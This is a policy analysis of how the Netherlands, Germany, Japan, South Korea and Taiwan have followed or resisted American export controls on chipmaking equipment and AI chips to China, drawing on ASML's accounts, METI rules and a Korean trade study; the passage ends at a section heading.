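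Cabinets usually hide such differences, so Beljaarts's doubts are more believable than a routine statement of unity. He mainly doubted American motives, though, and did not deny the military risk. His ministry also had to look after Dutch industry. The prime minister, Dick Schoof, was probably closer to Klever. He had once run the AIVD, and Techzine's *Dutch government 'harmonizes' ASML restrictions with US* describes him as much more sceptical of China than Rutte, who mainly tried to limit the loss of trade. If that is right, the Dutch government as a whole may have moved closer to support when Schoof replaced Rutte in July 2024, with no change in what Washington wanted.

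ASML's leaders shared Beljaarts's suspicion. Peter Wennink, who had recently retired as chief executive, said in July 2024 that the restrictions were mostly political. His successor, Christophe Fouquet, called them "economically motivated". Fouquet also predicted that Chinese plants would make chips at 7, 5 and eventually 3 nanometres with DUV machines, but with so many defects that production would not be economic. That prediction could be used to argue either that the controls were working, because of the defects, or that they were not, because China would still make the chips. ASML had billions of euros of sales at stake, which makes its view of American motives somewhat less reliable, and that view is not evidence of the Dutch government's motives.

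The cabinet went further in January 2025, when Klever announced that more equipment would need a licence from 1 April, including certain measuring and inspection tools. She stressed in the Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025) that the change covered only a very limited number of goods. Techzine reported that it affected few companies, among them ASML and the deposition toolmaker ASMI. Adding a few goods was an easy way to protect the exemption that BIS had granted Dutch equipment weeks before, so the January measure is weaker evidence of support than the refusals of 2024.

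### What ASML sold to China

Published figures for China's share of ASML's revenue in 2025 differ. Benson and Linafelter put it at 27 per cent and TrendForce at 33 per cent. ASML's annual accounts (2025) support neither figure as a share of total revenue. They show sales of goods and services worth €9.5 billion in China out of €32.7 billion worldwide, or 29 per cent.

The 33 per cent is a share of machine sales, which ASML calls net system sales. These were €24.5 billion and exclude €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades. The 27 per cent also seems to refer to machines, but only in the first half of the year. ASML reported that share for the first and second quarters, according to TrendForce, and it rose to 36 per cent in the fourth. Benson and Linafelter's figure for the United States, about 16 per cent, matches the American share of ASML's total revenue in 2024. That share fell to 12.5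 per cent in 2025.

| Year | Sales in China (€ billion) | Total sales (€ billion) | China's share of total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7.3 | 27.6 | 26.3% |
| 2024 | 10.2 | 28.3 | 36.1% |
| 2025 | 9.5 | 32.7 | 29.1% |

The same confusion affects the figures for earlier years. Caixin Global (2026) gives 29 per cent for 2023 and 36 per cent for 2024, but the first is probably a share of machine sales and the second is a share of all sales. Comparing them would understate the increase.

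ASML's Chinese revenue rose by 41 per cent in 2024, the first full year of the Dutch DUV controls. China's share of the company's sales had already risen from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, during the rush to buy before the controls took effect. In 2025 the share fell by seven percentage points, mostly because customers elsewhere bought more. Even if sales in China had stayed at their 2024 level, the share would have dropped to 30.6 per cent. ASML expects China to provide only about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026 and attributes the decline to weaker Chinese demand after two very strong years.

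ASML's accounts also give a rough idea of how the Dutch government used its licensing power. Plants in China bought about €8.1 billion worth of machines in 2025, a third of ASML's machine sales. None of these were EUV machines, which China could not buy. ASML's worldwide sales of machines other than EUV and DUV immersion came to only €2.6 billion, so at least about €5.5 billion of the sales to China must have been immersion machines, the kind that the Dutch lithography controls target.

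ASML does not publish its Chinese sales by model, and some of the immersion machines may have been too old to need a licence. But ASML could still sell the 1980Di, a version of the 1980i, to China in late 2025, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. The Dutch government had probably approved exports worth billions of euros. It was not necessarily defying Washington, because the American rule on these machines had applied only to advanced plants, while many buyers in China make older kinds of chips and some of the plants belong to foreign companies. Klever seems to have been right that the licence requirement was not an export ban.

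### Servicing the machines already in China

Reports differ on Dutch policy toward servicing ASML's machines in China. CSIS mentions an allegation that the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to service its machines there and supply spare parts. Techzine reports that Rutte's government departed from American policy several times, but only on ASML's freedom to do maintenance and repairs in China. Both could be true if they refer to different machines or years.

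ASML's figures rule out a complete stop to its servicing in China. If it sold about €8.1 billion worth of machines there in 2025 and earned €9.5 billion in total, roughly €1.4 billion came from servicing, parts and upgrades. Because ASML rounds the machine share to a whole percentage, the true figure could be between €1.3 billion and €1.6 billion. Much of that work may have been on older machines that no government wanted to restrict. Neither ASML nor the Dutch government publishes how much servicing the company still did on the most advanced DUV machines in China. Without that figure, an observer can't judge whether the Dutch had accepted the more painful limits on servicing.

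### Nexperia and the American affiliates rule

In September 2025 the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, a Nijmegen company that makes basic chips carmakers use in huge numbers. Its owner, the Chinese company Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. On 29 September BIS issued its affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions on listed companies to any business they owned at least half of, including Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, gave himself the power to block major decisions at the company. He used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods that no minister had invoked before.

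Karremans said that serious mismanagement at Nexperia threatened Europe's chip supply and technological knowledge, and he denied acting under American pressure. Papers from an Amsterdam court case later showed that American officials had pressed the Dutch in June, telling diplomats that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to qualify for an exemption. The court suspended the chief executive in October. As with the 2020 memo, the internal record contained an American request that was left out of the public explanation.

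China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers began to run short of chips. After Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce, BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November. Nine days later Karremans suspended his order. The timing does not show whether American or Chinese pressure mattered more, because both had eased within weeks of each other. A government that had acted only to satisfy Washington might have suspended the order once BIS suspended its rule, but China had also started allowing chip exports again, and Karremans presented the suspension as a gesture of goodwill towards Beijing. The court's suspension of the chief executive stayed in place, so the Dutch intervention was only partly undone.

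### Germany and the Zeiss optics

The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's only supplier of optical columns, and ASML owns 24.9 per cent of the holding company that controls it. When Zeiss sends these parts to the Netherlands, Dutch licensing covers the finished machine. German controls matter for parts sent directly to China and for tools made by other German companies.

In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that senior American officials had asked Germany to block shipments of Zeiss components to China, and that the German government was reluctant. Four months later Germany put etching and wafer inspection equipment on its national control list. Officials told CSIS that the purpose was to align with the American controls, and that more national controls could follow by mid-2025.

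Allen and Goldston mention different equipment from the Bloomberg report, so the two sources do not show that Berlin resisted in March and gave in by July. Germany may have accepted a request that required little sacrifice while continuing to resist the one about Zeiss. It may also have been planning the July list before the Americans brought up optics.

Germany had given its own reasons a year earlier. For decades its governments had hoped that trade would gradually change authoritarian states, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine discredited that idea. In its *Strategy on China* of July 2023, the government promised to review its national control lists in light of new technology and to take China's military-civil fusion into account. The promise is some evidence of support, but it did not commit Germany to any particular control.

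The officials' explanation does not establish Germany's motive for the July list. The German government may have wanted to spare its companies from having to follow two sets of rules, or feared that BIS would otherwise regulate them directly, as it had ASML. The officials seem more candid than Klever, since few governments like to admit copying another country, but they were speaking to a think tank in Washington, where an admission of alignment would have been welcome.

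Germany's national control list formally applies to exports to all countries, but officials told CSIS that EU members and other allies are effectively exempt from the restrictions on items Germany has added on its own. If a Chinese plant and an American one ordered the same etching tool, in practice only the Chinese order would face the restriction.

Germany's export control office has also been speeding up licensing through several rounds of simpler procedures, including one in March 2024 and another in January 2025. Sven Giegold, a state secretary in the economics ministry, said this made approvals faster without lowering the standard of scrutiny. Simpler procedures for harmless exports could free officials to examine difficult cases, or they could let more equipment through. A decision on Zeiss parts for a Chinese plant would be better evidence of German policy than the July list or licensing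 times, because a refusal would lose a leading German company a sale.

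## Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment

Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July 2023, almost six weeks before the Dutch controls took effect. The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, denied that Japan was following the United States. The Japanese list did differ from the American one, and it went further for some tools. But Japan did not adopt the American limits on what engineers may do in China, and it did not presume that licence applications should be denied.

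### The 23 types of equipment

Japan controls exports of chipmaking equipment under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. Article 48 lets the trade minister require licences for goods, and Article 25 does the same for technology. A cabinet order lists broad categories of goods, including equipment for making chips. An ordinance of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) sets the technical specifications that determine which machines are covered. In 2023 METI changed only the ordinance, according to its overview of the rule, *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023), so the government needed no new law.

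METI published a draft on 31 March, invited comments and issued the final version on 23 May. The main English-language sources give few details of the list, but *半導体製造装置23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023) summarises it. The paper is from the Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), which helps Japanese exporters and dates from the reforms after the Toshiba case.

| Step in making chips | Types of equipment | Examples |
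|---|---|---|
| Depositing thin films | 11 | Tools for cobalt, tungsten and ruthenium layers |
| Lithography | 4 | DUV immersion machines; protective covers for EUV masks |
| Cleaning | 3 | Tools that remove impurities in a vacuum |
| Etching | 3 | Tools for deep, narrow structures |
| Heat treatment | 1 | Tools that remove gaps inside thin films |
| Inspection | 1 | Tools that check EUV masks |

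CISTEC compared Japan's 11 types of deposition tool with the entry for such tools that BIS added to the American list in October 2022. One Japanese type covered at least about 95 per cent of what the American entry covered. The American entry included none of the other ten.

Washington may well have asked for the ten extra types of tool during the talks that led to the January 2023 understanding, so they are weaker evidence of support than if Tokyo had chosen them unprompted. BIS also had less need to list these tools itself, because American toolmakers already needed licences to supply advanced Chinese plants even with unlisted goods. The extra types show that METI's officials did their own technical work, but they are only modest evidence that Japan would have acted alone.

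### How the rule covers China without naming it

The licence requirement applies to every destination, but exporters can use a bulk licence for 42 countries and territories. These are the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement other than Russia and Japan, plus Taiwan and Singapore. Exports to about 160 other countries, including China, need an individual licence for each transaction.

Suppose Samsung orders the same Japanese etching tool for a plant in South Korea and for its plant in the Chinese city of Xi'an. The exporter can ship the tool to South Korea under a bulk licence but has to apply to METI for permission to ship it to Xi'an. The criterion for bulk licences, Wassenaar membership, looks neutral but excludes China. Officials made exceptions for two non-members that are important to the chip trade.

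At his press conference on 31 March 2023, Nishimura said that Japan was introducing measures it considered necessary and was not following the American rules of October 2022. He also said that the measures were not an embargo, and that METI might approve exports that posed no risk of military use. That fits the Reuters report that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial.

Other accounts linked the rule more openly to the United States and China. Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reported that Japan had aligned itself with the United States and, in its headline, that the ministry had exports to China in mind. METI wrote that it had considered "the latest export control developments in relevant countries", as well as the need to prevent military use and to supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement. METI might have written this if its officials had looked at the American rules and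 decided for themselves, which would be compatible with Nishimura's statement, or if it had agreed to American requests and did not want to admit it.

Nishimura said he understood from contacts with companies that the controls would have a limited effect on them. According to CSIS, the controls directly concerned products of Nikon, Tokyo Electron, Screen and Advantest, so these companies had reason to pay attention. China still accounted for about half of Japan's chipmaking equipment sales in 2024, which is consistent with his prediction, although much of this equipment may have been for older kinds of chips. If the controls did have little effect on the companies, Japan's agreement to them in 2023 is weak evidence of support, as is Dutch agreement to the first controls on DUV machines.

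### Where the American rules go further

The Japanese controls cover some of what a Chinese plant needs to keep its machines running. METI requires licences for software designed for use with the listed machines, and the control list also includes their parts and accessories. A Japanese toolmaker may therefore need a licence to send a software update or a replacement part for a listed machine in China.

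METI's 2023 overview mentions technology for designing and manufacturing the listed machines but not for repairing them. This omission looks more like a choice than a legal limit. METI requires licences for technology used to install, maintain or repair certain materials that absorb radio waves, and it could probably do the same for chipmaking equipment.

Japan's controls differ most from America's in how they treat people. A Japanese engineer, unlike an American, can work at an advanced Chinese chip plant without a licence, unless the work relates to weapons of mass destruction. She would still need a licence to hand over controlled designs from her former employer.

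| Subject | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Review of applications | Case by case | Often a presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Software and parts for listed machines | Almost any American item for an advanced Chinese plant |
| Work by citizens in China | Only work related to weapons of mass destruction | Also work that supports advanced chipmaking |
| Named buyers | A warning list based on weapons risks | The Entity List, which includes major chip companies |
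| Unlisted goods | Licence if they may be used for weapons | Licence also if they are for advanced chipmaking |

METI tells exporters that Japan's list of named buyers, the End User List, is "not an embargo list". An exporter that wants to sell to a listed organisation must apply for a licence unless the goods will clearly not be used for weapons. An exporter might therefore sell an ordinary office printer to a listed Chinese company without a licence. Under the American list, BIS can require a licence for a listed company's purchases even if they have nothing to do with weapons.

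These gaps affect Japanese companies' income as well as Chinese plants. Tokyo would have left gaps in roughly these places either if it wanted to give up as few sales as possible or if it worried about weapons but not about China's chip industry as a whole.

### Additions to the lists from 2024 to 2026

Japan has kept changing its controls since 2023. In September 2024 it extended them to scanning electron microscopes and technology for an advanced transistor design, according to CSIS. The next month the two leading members of the US House committee on China wrote to the Japanese ambassador asking for "urgent action" on equipment sales to China. BIS nevertheless considered Japan's controls sufficient to exempt Japanese equipment from its wider foreign direct product rule that December.

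In January 2025 METI announced plans to control 21 more items, and the controls took effect on 28 May. METI set out the details in *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025). The new controls covered further tools for etching, deposition, heat treatment, cleaning and inspection, as well as nanoimprint machines, which Canon makes and which stamp circuit patterns instead of printing them with light.

One new entry covers equipment for upgrading DUV immersion machines, including those that Chinese plants may already own. Its criteria include raising a machine's output by as little as 1 per cent. Without this entry, a plant could have bought an older machine that needed no licence and upgraded it later.

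METI also adjusted some of its 2023 entries. One kind of etching tool had needed a licence only if, among other things, its gas valves switched in under 300 milliseconds. METI raised the limit to 500 milliseconds, which brought slower tools under control. It relaxed another entry, for tools that deposit a type of carbon film. Officials who wanted only to look cooperative could have left these details alone, since few people outside the industry would have noticed. But the changes came soon after BIS granted Japan its exemption, and a ministry anxious to keep it would also have been careful about details.

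The same package put AI chips on the Japanese list for the first time. A chip needed a licence if its total processing performance was at least 6,000 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. In METI's example, a chip has two processors that each perform 200 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400

That chip exceeds the performance threshold, but a designer could have escaped the rule by slowing the chip's connections. METI closed this gap by dropping the data-transfer condition in a further amendment that took effect on 14 February 2026, although METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025) described the change as a revision of wording. Because American companies design most AI chips, the rule probably costs Japanese firms little. Its main use may be to stop dealers in Japan from reselling American chips to China.

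METI changed its controls on unlisted goods in October 2025. Ryuta Hamamoto, whose company sells export control software, describes the effect in *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (2026). Previously, a Japanese trading company selling ordinary chips to a Chinese electronics firm had to check whether the chips might go into conventional weapons only if METI told it to. Now it has to investigate the buyer and the intended use itself. The same applies to sellers of some inspection equipment.

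At the same time METI added organisations of concern for conventional weapons to the End User List. The list grew by 87 to 835 organisations from 15 countries and regions, according to METI's *Review of the End User List* (2025). Japanese officials had earlier told CSIS that they planned a list of military buyers who might divert goods, and this revision partly provided one. It brought the Japanese system a little closer to the American one, but Japan's test is still whether the goods might be used for weapons.

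The February 2026 amendment added no chipmaking machines. Its main new entry covers products containing large field-programmable chips, whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. These chips already needed licences, but exporters could avoid the requirement by building them into a larger product. Hamamoto found no further change to these controls by 6 November 2026. A package that METI opened for comment in October would make only minor changes to the electronics entries he examined.

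### Licence refusals and prosecutions

The length of the list and the number of named buyers don't show how METI decides licence applications. Hamamoto says that licences for advanced equipment bound for China "face a high bar" and that the rule works as a substantial restriction. He advises exporters, so he may know how officials behave, but he also has an interest in making the rules sound demanding, and he doesn't say how many applications METI has refused.

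Comparing METI's decisions on two similar applications would be more useful than counting refusals. One might be for a Chinese plant that makes older chips and the other for a plant with military customers. If METI approved the first and refused the second, it would be applying the test that Nishimura described. If it approved both, the licence requirement would be close to a formality.

The available enforcement figures are of little use for judging sales to China. Hamamoto reports that, by METI's count, 52 per cent of violations of the foreign exchange law in the 2024 fiscal year came from classification errors, in which an exporter wrongly judged whether its product was on the control list. The figure covers all kinds of goods, and it does not show whether METI would pursue a large toolmaker that broke the rules on purpose.

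A lack of prosecutions would also be weak evidence of leniency, because chipmaking machines are hard to smuggle and buyers usually need the maker's engineers to install them. A company as visible as Tokyo Electron would take a great risk by selling one without a licence. Parts, software and second-hand machines are easier to divert, so cases involving them would be better evidence of how hard Japanese investigators are looking.

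### Chinese threats and retaliation

China objected as soon as Japan announced its plans in 2023. A foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, threatened retaliation against Japan and the Netherlands, and Chinese diplomats raised the two countries' arrangement with the United States at the World Trade Organization. On 3 July, three weeks before the Japanese controls took effect, Beijing announced licence requirements for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. Hamamoto treats these as a countermeasure. But the Dutch government had published its order three days earlier, and China was also in a dispute with Washington, so the timing does not show that Japan was the target.

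Beijing threatened Japan again in 2024, when Tokyo was considering further controls, according to a Bloomberg report that CSIS cites. After METI announced its plans in January 2025, the Chinese commerce ministry accused "certain countries" of abusing export controls to suppress China's chip industry, and reserved the right to respond.

China took much heavier measures in 2026, but over a different dispute. In November 2025 Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had suggested that the country's armed forces could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. On 6 January China banned exports of dual-use goods that would strengthen Japan's military (Mondaq, *China imposes escalated export controls on dual use items to Japan*). On 24 February it barred dual-use exports to 20 Japanese organisations, including a shipbuilding company of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and the National Defense Academy. *Export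 curbs issued against Japanese entities with military connections* (Wang 2026), published in the state newspaper, quotes officials and experts as saying that China wanted Japan to withdraw its remarks on Taiwan and stop rearming.

China put another 20 organisations on a watch list the same day, and in June it added 20 more to both that list and its export control list. China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026) again gave Japan's military plans as the reason. The June order also banned people and companies outside China from supplying the barred organisations with dual-use goods of Chinese origin, according to CISTEC's *中国当局が日本企業等を「輸出規制管理リスト」(計20団体)及び「注視リスト」(計20団体)に追加掲載（速報）* (2026). Beijing criticises Washington for using extraterritorial rules of this kind.

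The measure closest to the chip trade came on 8 September. Chinese importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical chipmakers use to form thin films, now have to pay deposits of up to 99.2 per cent. Chan and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*, report that Beijing called this a provisional response to unfairly cheap imports. They place it among China's measures against Japan since the Taiwan dispute. Japan protested publicly.

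Beijing did not cite Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment as a reason for its 2026 measures. But the measures show that China is willing to do serious harm to Japanese companies when it is angry with their government, so Japanese officials had reason to worry in 2023 about naming China.

### Quiet support or the least Washington would accept

Japan may have wanted the controls and kept quiet about China to protect its companies. The best evidence for this is a June 2021 report in which an advisory committee to METI recommended closer cooperation on export controls with like-minded countries. CISTEC describes the 2023 controls as the first step in carrying out that recommendation. The report came 16 months before BIS issued its October 2022 rules, so it cannot have been a response to them. But the committee recommended a general approach, which a government could follow without restricting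 23 types of equipment that its companies sell to China.

Japan may instead have given the United States as little as it could. That would explain why it acted only after the United States asked, why METI promised to consider applications on their merits, and why Japanese engineers may still work in advanced Chinese plants. It would also explain why Japan added equipment to its controls in 2025, since doing so helped protect the exemption from BIS.

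This second reading explains METI's later decisions less well. The October 2025 rules made Japanese companies investigate buyers of ordinary chips, and the February 2026 rules covered products containing programmable chips. Neither change was an obvious way to keep the American exemption, which concerned chipmaking equipment. Hamamoto says that the rule on programmable chips did not come from a Wassenaar agreement and calls it distinctively Japanese. If so, the rule is good evidence that METI has aims of its own, though Washington may have asked for it privately.

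Japan probably supports controls on goods that could strengthen China's armed forces, and would keep some of them without American pressure. It is less likely that Japan would have chosen the full list of chipmaking equipment on its own, or that it shares the American aim of holding back China's chip industry. Japan's silence about China does little to show whether it supports the controls or only acquiesces, since a government doing either would fear retaliation.

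Fear of Chinese retaliation may not fully explain why Japan's export rules don't name China. By 2026 Takaichi had spoken openly about defending Taiwan, China had retaliated, and Japan was protesting publicly. Naming China in an export rule would have worsened the dispute less than in 2023, but METI kept its country-neutral wording. Officials may have feared even worse retaliation, or they may have had no need to change a rule that already let them block any machine bound for China.

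## South Korea and Taiwan: chipmakers that depend on American permission

South Korean and Taiwanese companies matter to the American controls more as buyers of chipmaking equipment, whereas Dutch and Japanese companies matter mainly as sellers. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC run plants in China with American machines, and since the end of 2025 they have needed annual permission from BIS to bring in more. BIS can therefore control much of what these companies do without help from Seoul or Taipei. South Korea's government has mostly let it do so. Taiwan's government added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025, and did not mention the United States when it explained why.

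### From waivers to annual licences

Samsung makes flash storage chips in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash storage in Dalian, at a plant it bought from Intel. TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing. According to CSIS, the two South Korean companies put more than $20 billion into Dalian and Xi'an in 2020 and 2021, shortly before the American rules changed.

The October 2022 rules required a licence for almost any American tool or spare part bound for an advanced plant in China, whoever owned it. BIS gave the three companies one-year waivers. In 2023 it gave the South Korean plants longer-lasting permission by expanding its validated end-user programme, which dates from 2007. A committee from several American departments vets a plant in advance, and suppliers can then ship approved items to it without applying for a licence each time. TSMC's Nanjing plant later received the same status.

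BIS announced in August 2025 that it would end the arrangement. BIS complained in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that no American-owned plant had this privilege. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said he wanted to close loopholes that put American companies at a competitive disadvantage. An ally could reasonably conclude that the decision was partly about trade.

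The formal notice, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), removed the three South Korean-owned plants from the programme from 31 December. BIS expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 495 hours, or just under half an hour per application. That estimate covers filling in the forms but leaves out what a company loses while it waits for a decision or if BIS refuses the licence.

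On 30 December 2025, the day before the old status ended, sources told Reuters that Samsung and SK Hynix had licences to import chipmaking equipment into China throughout 2026 (The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*). Two days later, TSMC announced a similar licence for its Nanjing plant and said the licence would ensure "uninterrupted fab operations" (Reuters, carried by LexisNexis).

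| Period | South Korean plants' permission | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | Waiver | One year |
| October 2023 to December 2025 | Validated end-user status | No fixed end, but BIS could withdraw it |
| 2026 | Annual licence | One year |
| 2027 | Not yet issued on 9 December 2026 | – |

The last row comes from 권 (2026), *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민*. With three weeks left, the companies did not know whether they could bring American equipment into their Chinese plants in January. That week, the text of the American defence bill exempted existing foreign-owned plants in China from its new equipment controls, as 홍 (2026) also reported in *美, 對中 반도체 규제 강화...삼성·SK 中공장은 예외*. But the exemption would not replace the annual licence.

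### Upgrades, expansion and the New York plan

When BIS withdrew the old status, it said it intended to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not expansion or technology upgrades. In practice it seems to have been more flexible about upgrades. Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that both companies were raising their spending on equipment for existing production lines in China through 2027. According to Коммерсантъ's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026), the companies wanted to make more advanced memory chips there, and Samsung told Reuters it was working closely with Washington. BIS may have relaxed its policy, or it may treat replacing an old tool with a newer model as normal operation.

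Washington has been stricter about expansion. SK Hynix wanted to fill empty space at its Dalian plant with more American tools, but by early November 2026 the Commerce Department had neither approved nor formally refused the request (이, 2026, *美 상무부, SK하이닉스 中 다롄 공장 증설용 장비 허가 보류…뉴욕 투자에도 영향*). The company had planned to use income from Dalian to help pay for a $45 billion investment in New York (Lee, 2026, *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*). On 4 December Reuters reported that SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, had dropped the New York plan. Solidigm said only that it was considering various options and had decided nothing. If the Reuters report is right, the delay had the same effect as a refusal, and lost the United States a large investment it had been trying to attract.

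Samsung and SK Hynix were quietly testing Chinese chipmaking tools in August 2026 in case Washington tightened its rules on equipment and maintenance, according to the Thai business newspaper bangkokbiznews (2026). The Chinese tools cost 20 to 30 per cent less than Western ones. If they prove good enough, BIS will lose some of its power over these plants, and China's toolmakers will gain two of the world's most demanding customers.

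### Why the companies' compliance says so little

On 19 November 2026 a new American rule took effect for companies that make chips to other firms' designs. Until then, TSMC could check the computing power of certain Chinese designs itself and make the chips without a licence if they fell below the American limits. It now has to presume that an affected customer's advanced chips need a licence.

By the next day, TSMC had called a halt to affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained an American licence, according to a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources and carried by The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). It would generally still offer Chinese designers its older 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips used no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. It also told staff to look more closely at customers' owners and shipping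 routes, including orders placed through Japan, Europe and the United States. Samsung reportedly suspended some shipments too. TSMC said publicly only that it would comply with the regulations "as applicable".

TSMC would have complied whether Taiwan's government supported the rule, opposed it or had no opinion, so its compliance is not evidence of the government's view. The same goes for TSMC's decision in 2020 to stop supplying Huawei, then its second-largest customer, after Washington extended the foreign direct product rule. A chipmaker that loses access to American equipment and software cannot run its factories for long, so no Chinese customer is worth the risk.

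Even failures to comply are hard to interpret. In late 2024 the research firm TechInsights found parts made by TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. The parts appeared to match chips TSMC had made for another Chinese company, Sophgo. TSMC alerted the American authorities and stopped supplying Sophgo, but it could still face a penalty of $1 billion or more. CSIS calls this TSMC's "illicit support of Huawei". That suggests more intent than the evidence shows, because a customer can deceive a careful manufacturer by hiding the real buyer. CSIS also mentions a TSMC chip found in a Huawei laptop, but TechInsights dated that chip to 2020, around the time the American ban took effect, so it may have come from legal stock.

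The companies rarely say what they think of the controls. 권 describes Samsung and SK Hynix as cautious about discussing American policy. An unnamed industry expert told him that companies can't easily speak out and that the South Korean government should negotiate for them. A company waiting for next year's licence has a reason to keep quiet. To learn what Seoul and Taipei want, an observer has to look at what they do when they go beyond the American rules or when those rules leave them a choice.

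### Seoul lets BIS do the refusing

South Korea had a lot to lose from restricting sales to China. In 2022 about 60 per cent of its chip exports, worth $66 billion, went to customers there, though some were companies such as Apple that only assemble their products in China. CSIS attributes Seoul's caution to this dependence on exports and to fear of Chinese retaliation. That fear has some basis, because after South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system, China cut back tourism to the country and made it very hard for the South Korean retailer Lotte to do business.

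In December 2024, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to South Korean high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment, but exempted Dutch and Japanese equipment. The South Korean industry ministry reacted mildly, saying the effect on the country's companies would be limited. This was plausible for memory, since the main buyers of high-bandwidth memory were American companies such as Nvidia.

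Washington had used the same kind of exemption as an incentive before. When it applied the foreign direct product rule to exports to Russia in February 2022, it exempted countries with similar controls of their own. South Korea, which had stayed out of the 2014 sanctions on Russia, was not on the first list, but it tightened its controls and won an exemption within two weeks. For China, however, South Korea still had no comparable controls on chipmaking equipment three months after BIS issued its rule.

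The two cases suggest that South Korea acts quickly when it wants an exemption enough. It sold far less to Russia than to China, so joining the sanctions on Russia cost it less. It also had less to gain from the exemption in 2024. Suppose a Chinese AI company orders high-bandwidth memory from Samsung. If South Korea had its own control, an official in Seoul would have to refuse the order, and Beijing could blame South Korea. Without one, Samsung still loses the sale, but BIS refuses the order and the South Korean government can tell Beijing that it did not.

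Seoul's public statements do little to show whether this is reluctance or convenience. In September 2024 the trade minister, Inkyo Cheong, said, "Economic security requires more than unilateral action." CSIS takes this as a sign that South Korea had become more open to controls outside the traditional international agreements. The remark could equally be a polite complaint about Washington acting alone.

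China is also trying to influence South Korea's choice. According to Lee, the state-run *Global Times* urged South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure after the dispute over Dalian became public in November 2026. Lee considers China's concern self-interested but thinks Washington has given too little weight to the commercial burden on these companies.

### Kim and Cho's estimate of the losses

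Kim and Cho, two researchers at the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade, made the most detailed attempt to measure that burden in *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports* (2024). They took monthly export data for very narrow product categories from January 2018 to March 2024, matched the categories to the American control list, and looked for changes after three rounds of controls, in 2020, 2022 and 2023.

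Their model is a gravity equation, a standard tool for explaining trade between countries. In simplified form it is

ln(exports) = β₀ + β₁D₂₀₂₀ + β₂D₂₀₂₂ + β₃D₂₀₂₃ + fixed effects + error

Each *D* equals 1 for a listed product going to China or Hong Kong after that round of controls, and 0 otherwise. The fixed effects remove lasting differences in what each country buys, changes in a country's overall demand, and worldwide changes in demand for a product. If a glut of memory chips had cut sales by a third everywhere, for example, the drop would not change the estimated effect of the controls.

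For all listed chip products, Kim and Cho estimated β₂ at −0.147. Because the equation uses logarithms, the percentage change is

e^(−0.147) − 1 = −0.137

or a fall of 13.7 per cent. They found no significant change in the value of exports after the 2020 or 2023 controls.

| Exports to China and Hong Kong | Estimated change after October 2022 |
|---|---|
| All listed chip products, by value | −13.7% |
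| Memory chips, by value | −31.9% |
| Discrete devices (single-function components), by value | −26% |
| Parts for discrete devices, by value | −43% |
| Memory chips, price per unit | −34.6% |
| Memory chips, quantity | No significant change |

Kim and Cho infer from the last two rows that South Korean companies kept selling about as many memory chips to China but switched to cheaper kinds that the controls did not cover. That is possible, but the October 2022 rules did not ban ordinary sales of memory chips to China, and BIS did not separately control high-bandwidth memory until December 2024. If the controls caused the fall of almost a third, they must have done so mostly indirectly. For instance, Chinese companies that could not buy American AI processors would need less of the expensive memory that goes with them. Chinese buyers may also have wanted cheaper memory that year for other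 reasons, and the model could not separate those from the effects of the controls.

Another weakness is the way Kim and Cho match products to the controls. About 92 per cent of South Korea's chip exports to China and Hong Kong fall into categories with an American control number, which leaves only a small group of unlisted products for comparison. Many of the listed products needed no new licence, and Kim and Cho acknowledge that the control numbers do not always identify the affected products well. An earlier study by Hayakawa, whose method they follow, found that South Korean and Taiwanese chip exports fell after the 2020 controls, whereas Kim and Cho find no fall for South Korea.

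The estimates are good evidence that South Korean exports to China did worse after October 2022 than the model would predict, but weaker evidence that the controls caused the whole difference. Even if the controls caused all of it, the loss would not show whether South Korea supported them, because BIS imposed the rules and Seoul did not choose the loss. The loss would help explain why Seoul was slow to add restrictions of its own.

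### Prosecutions for leaking memory technology

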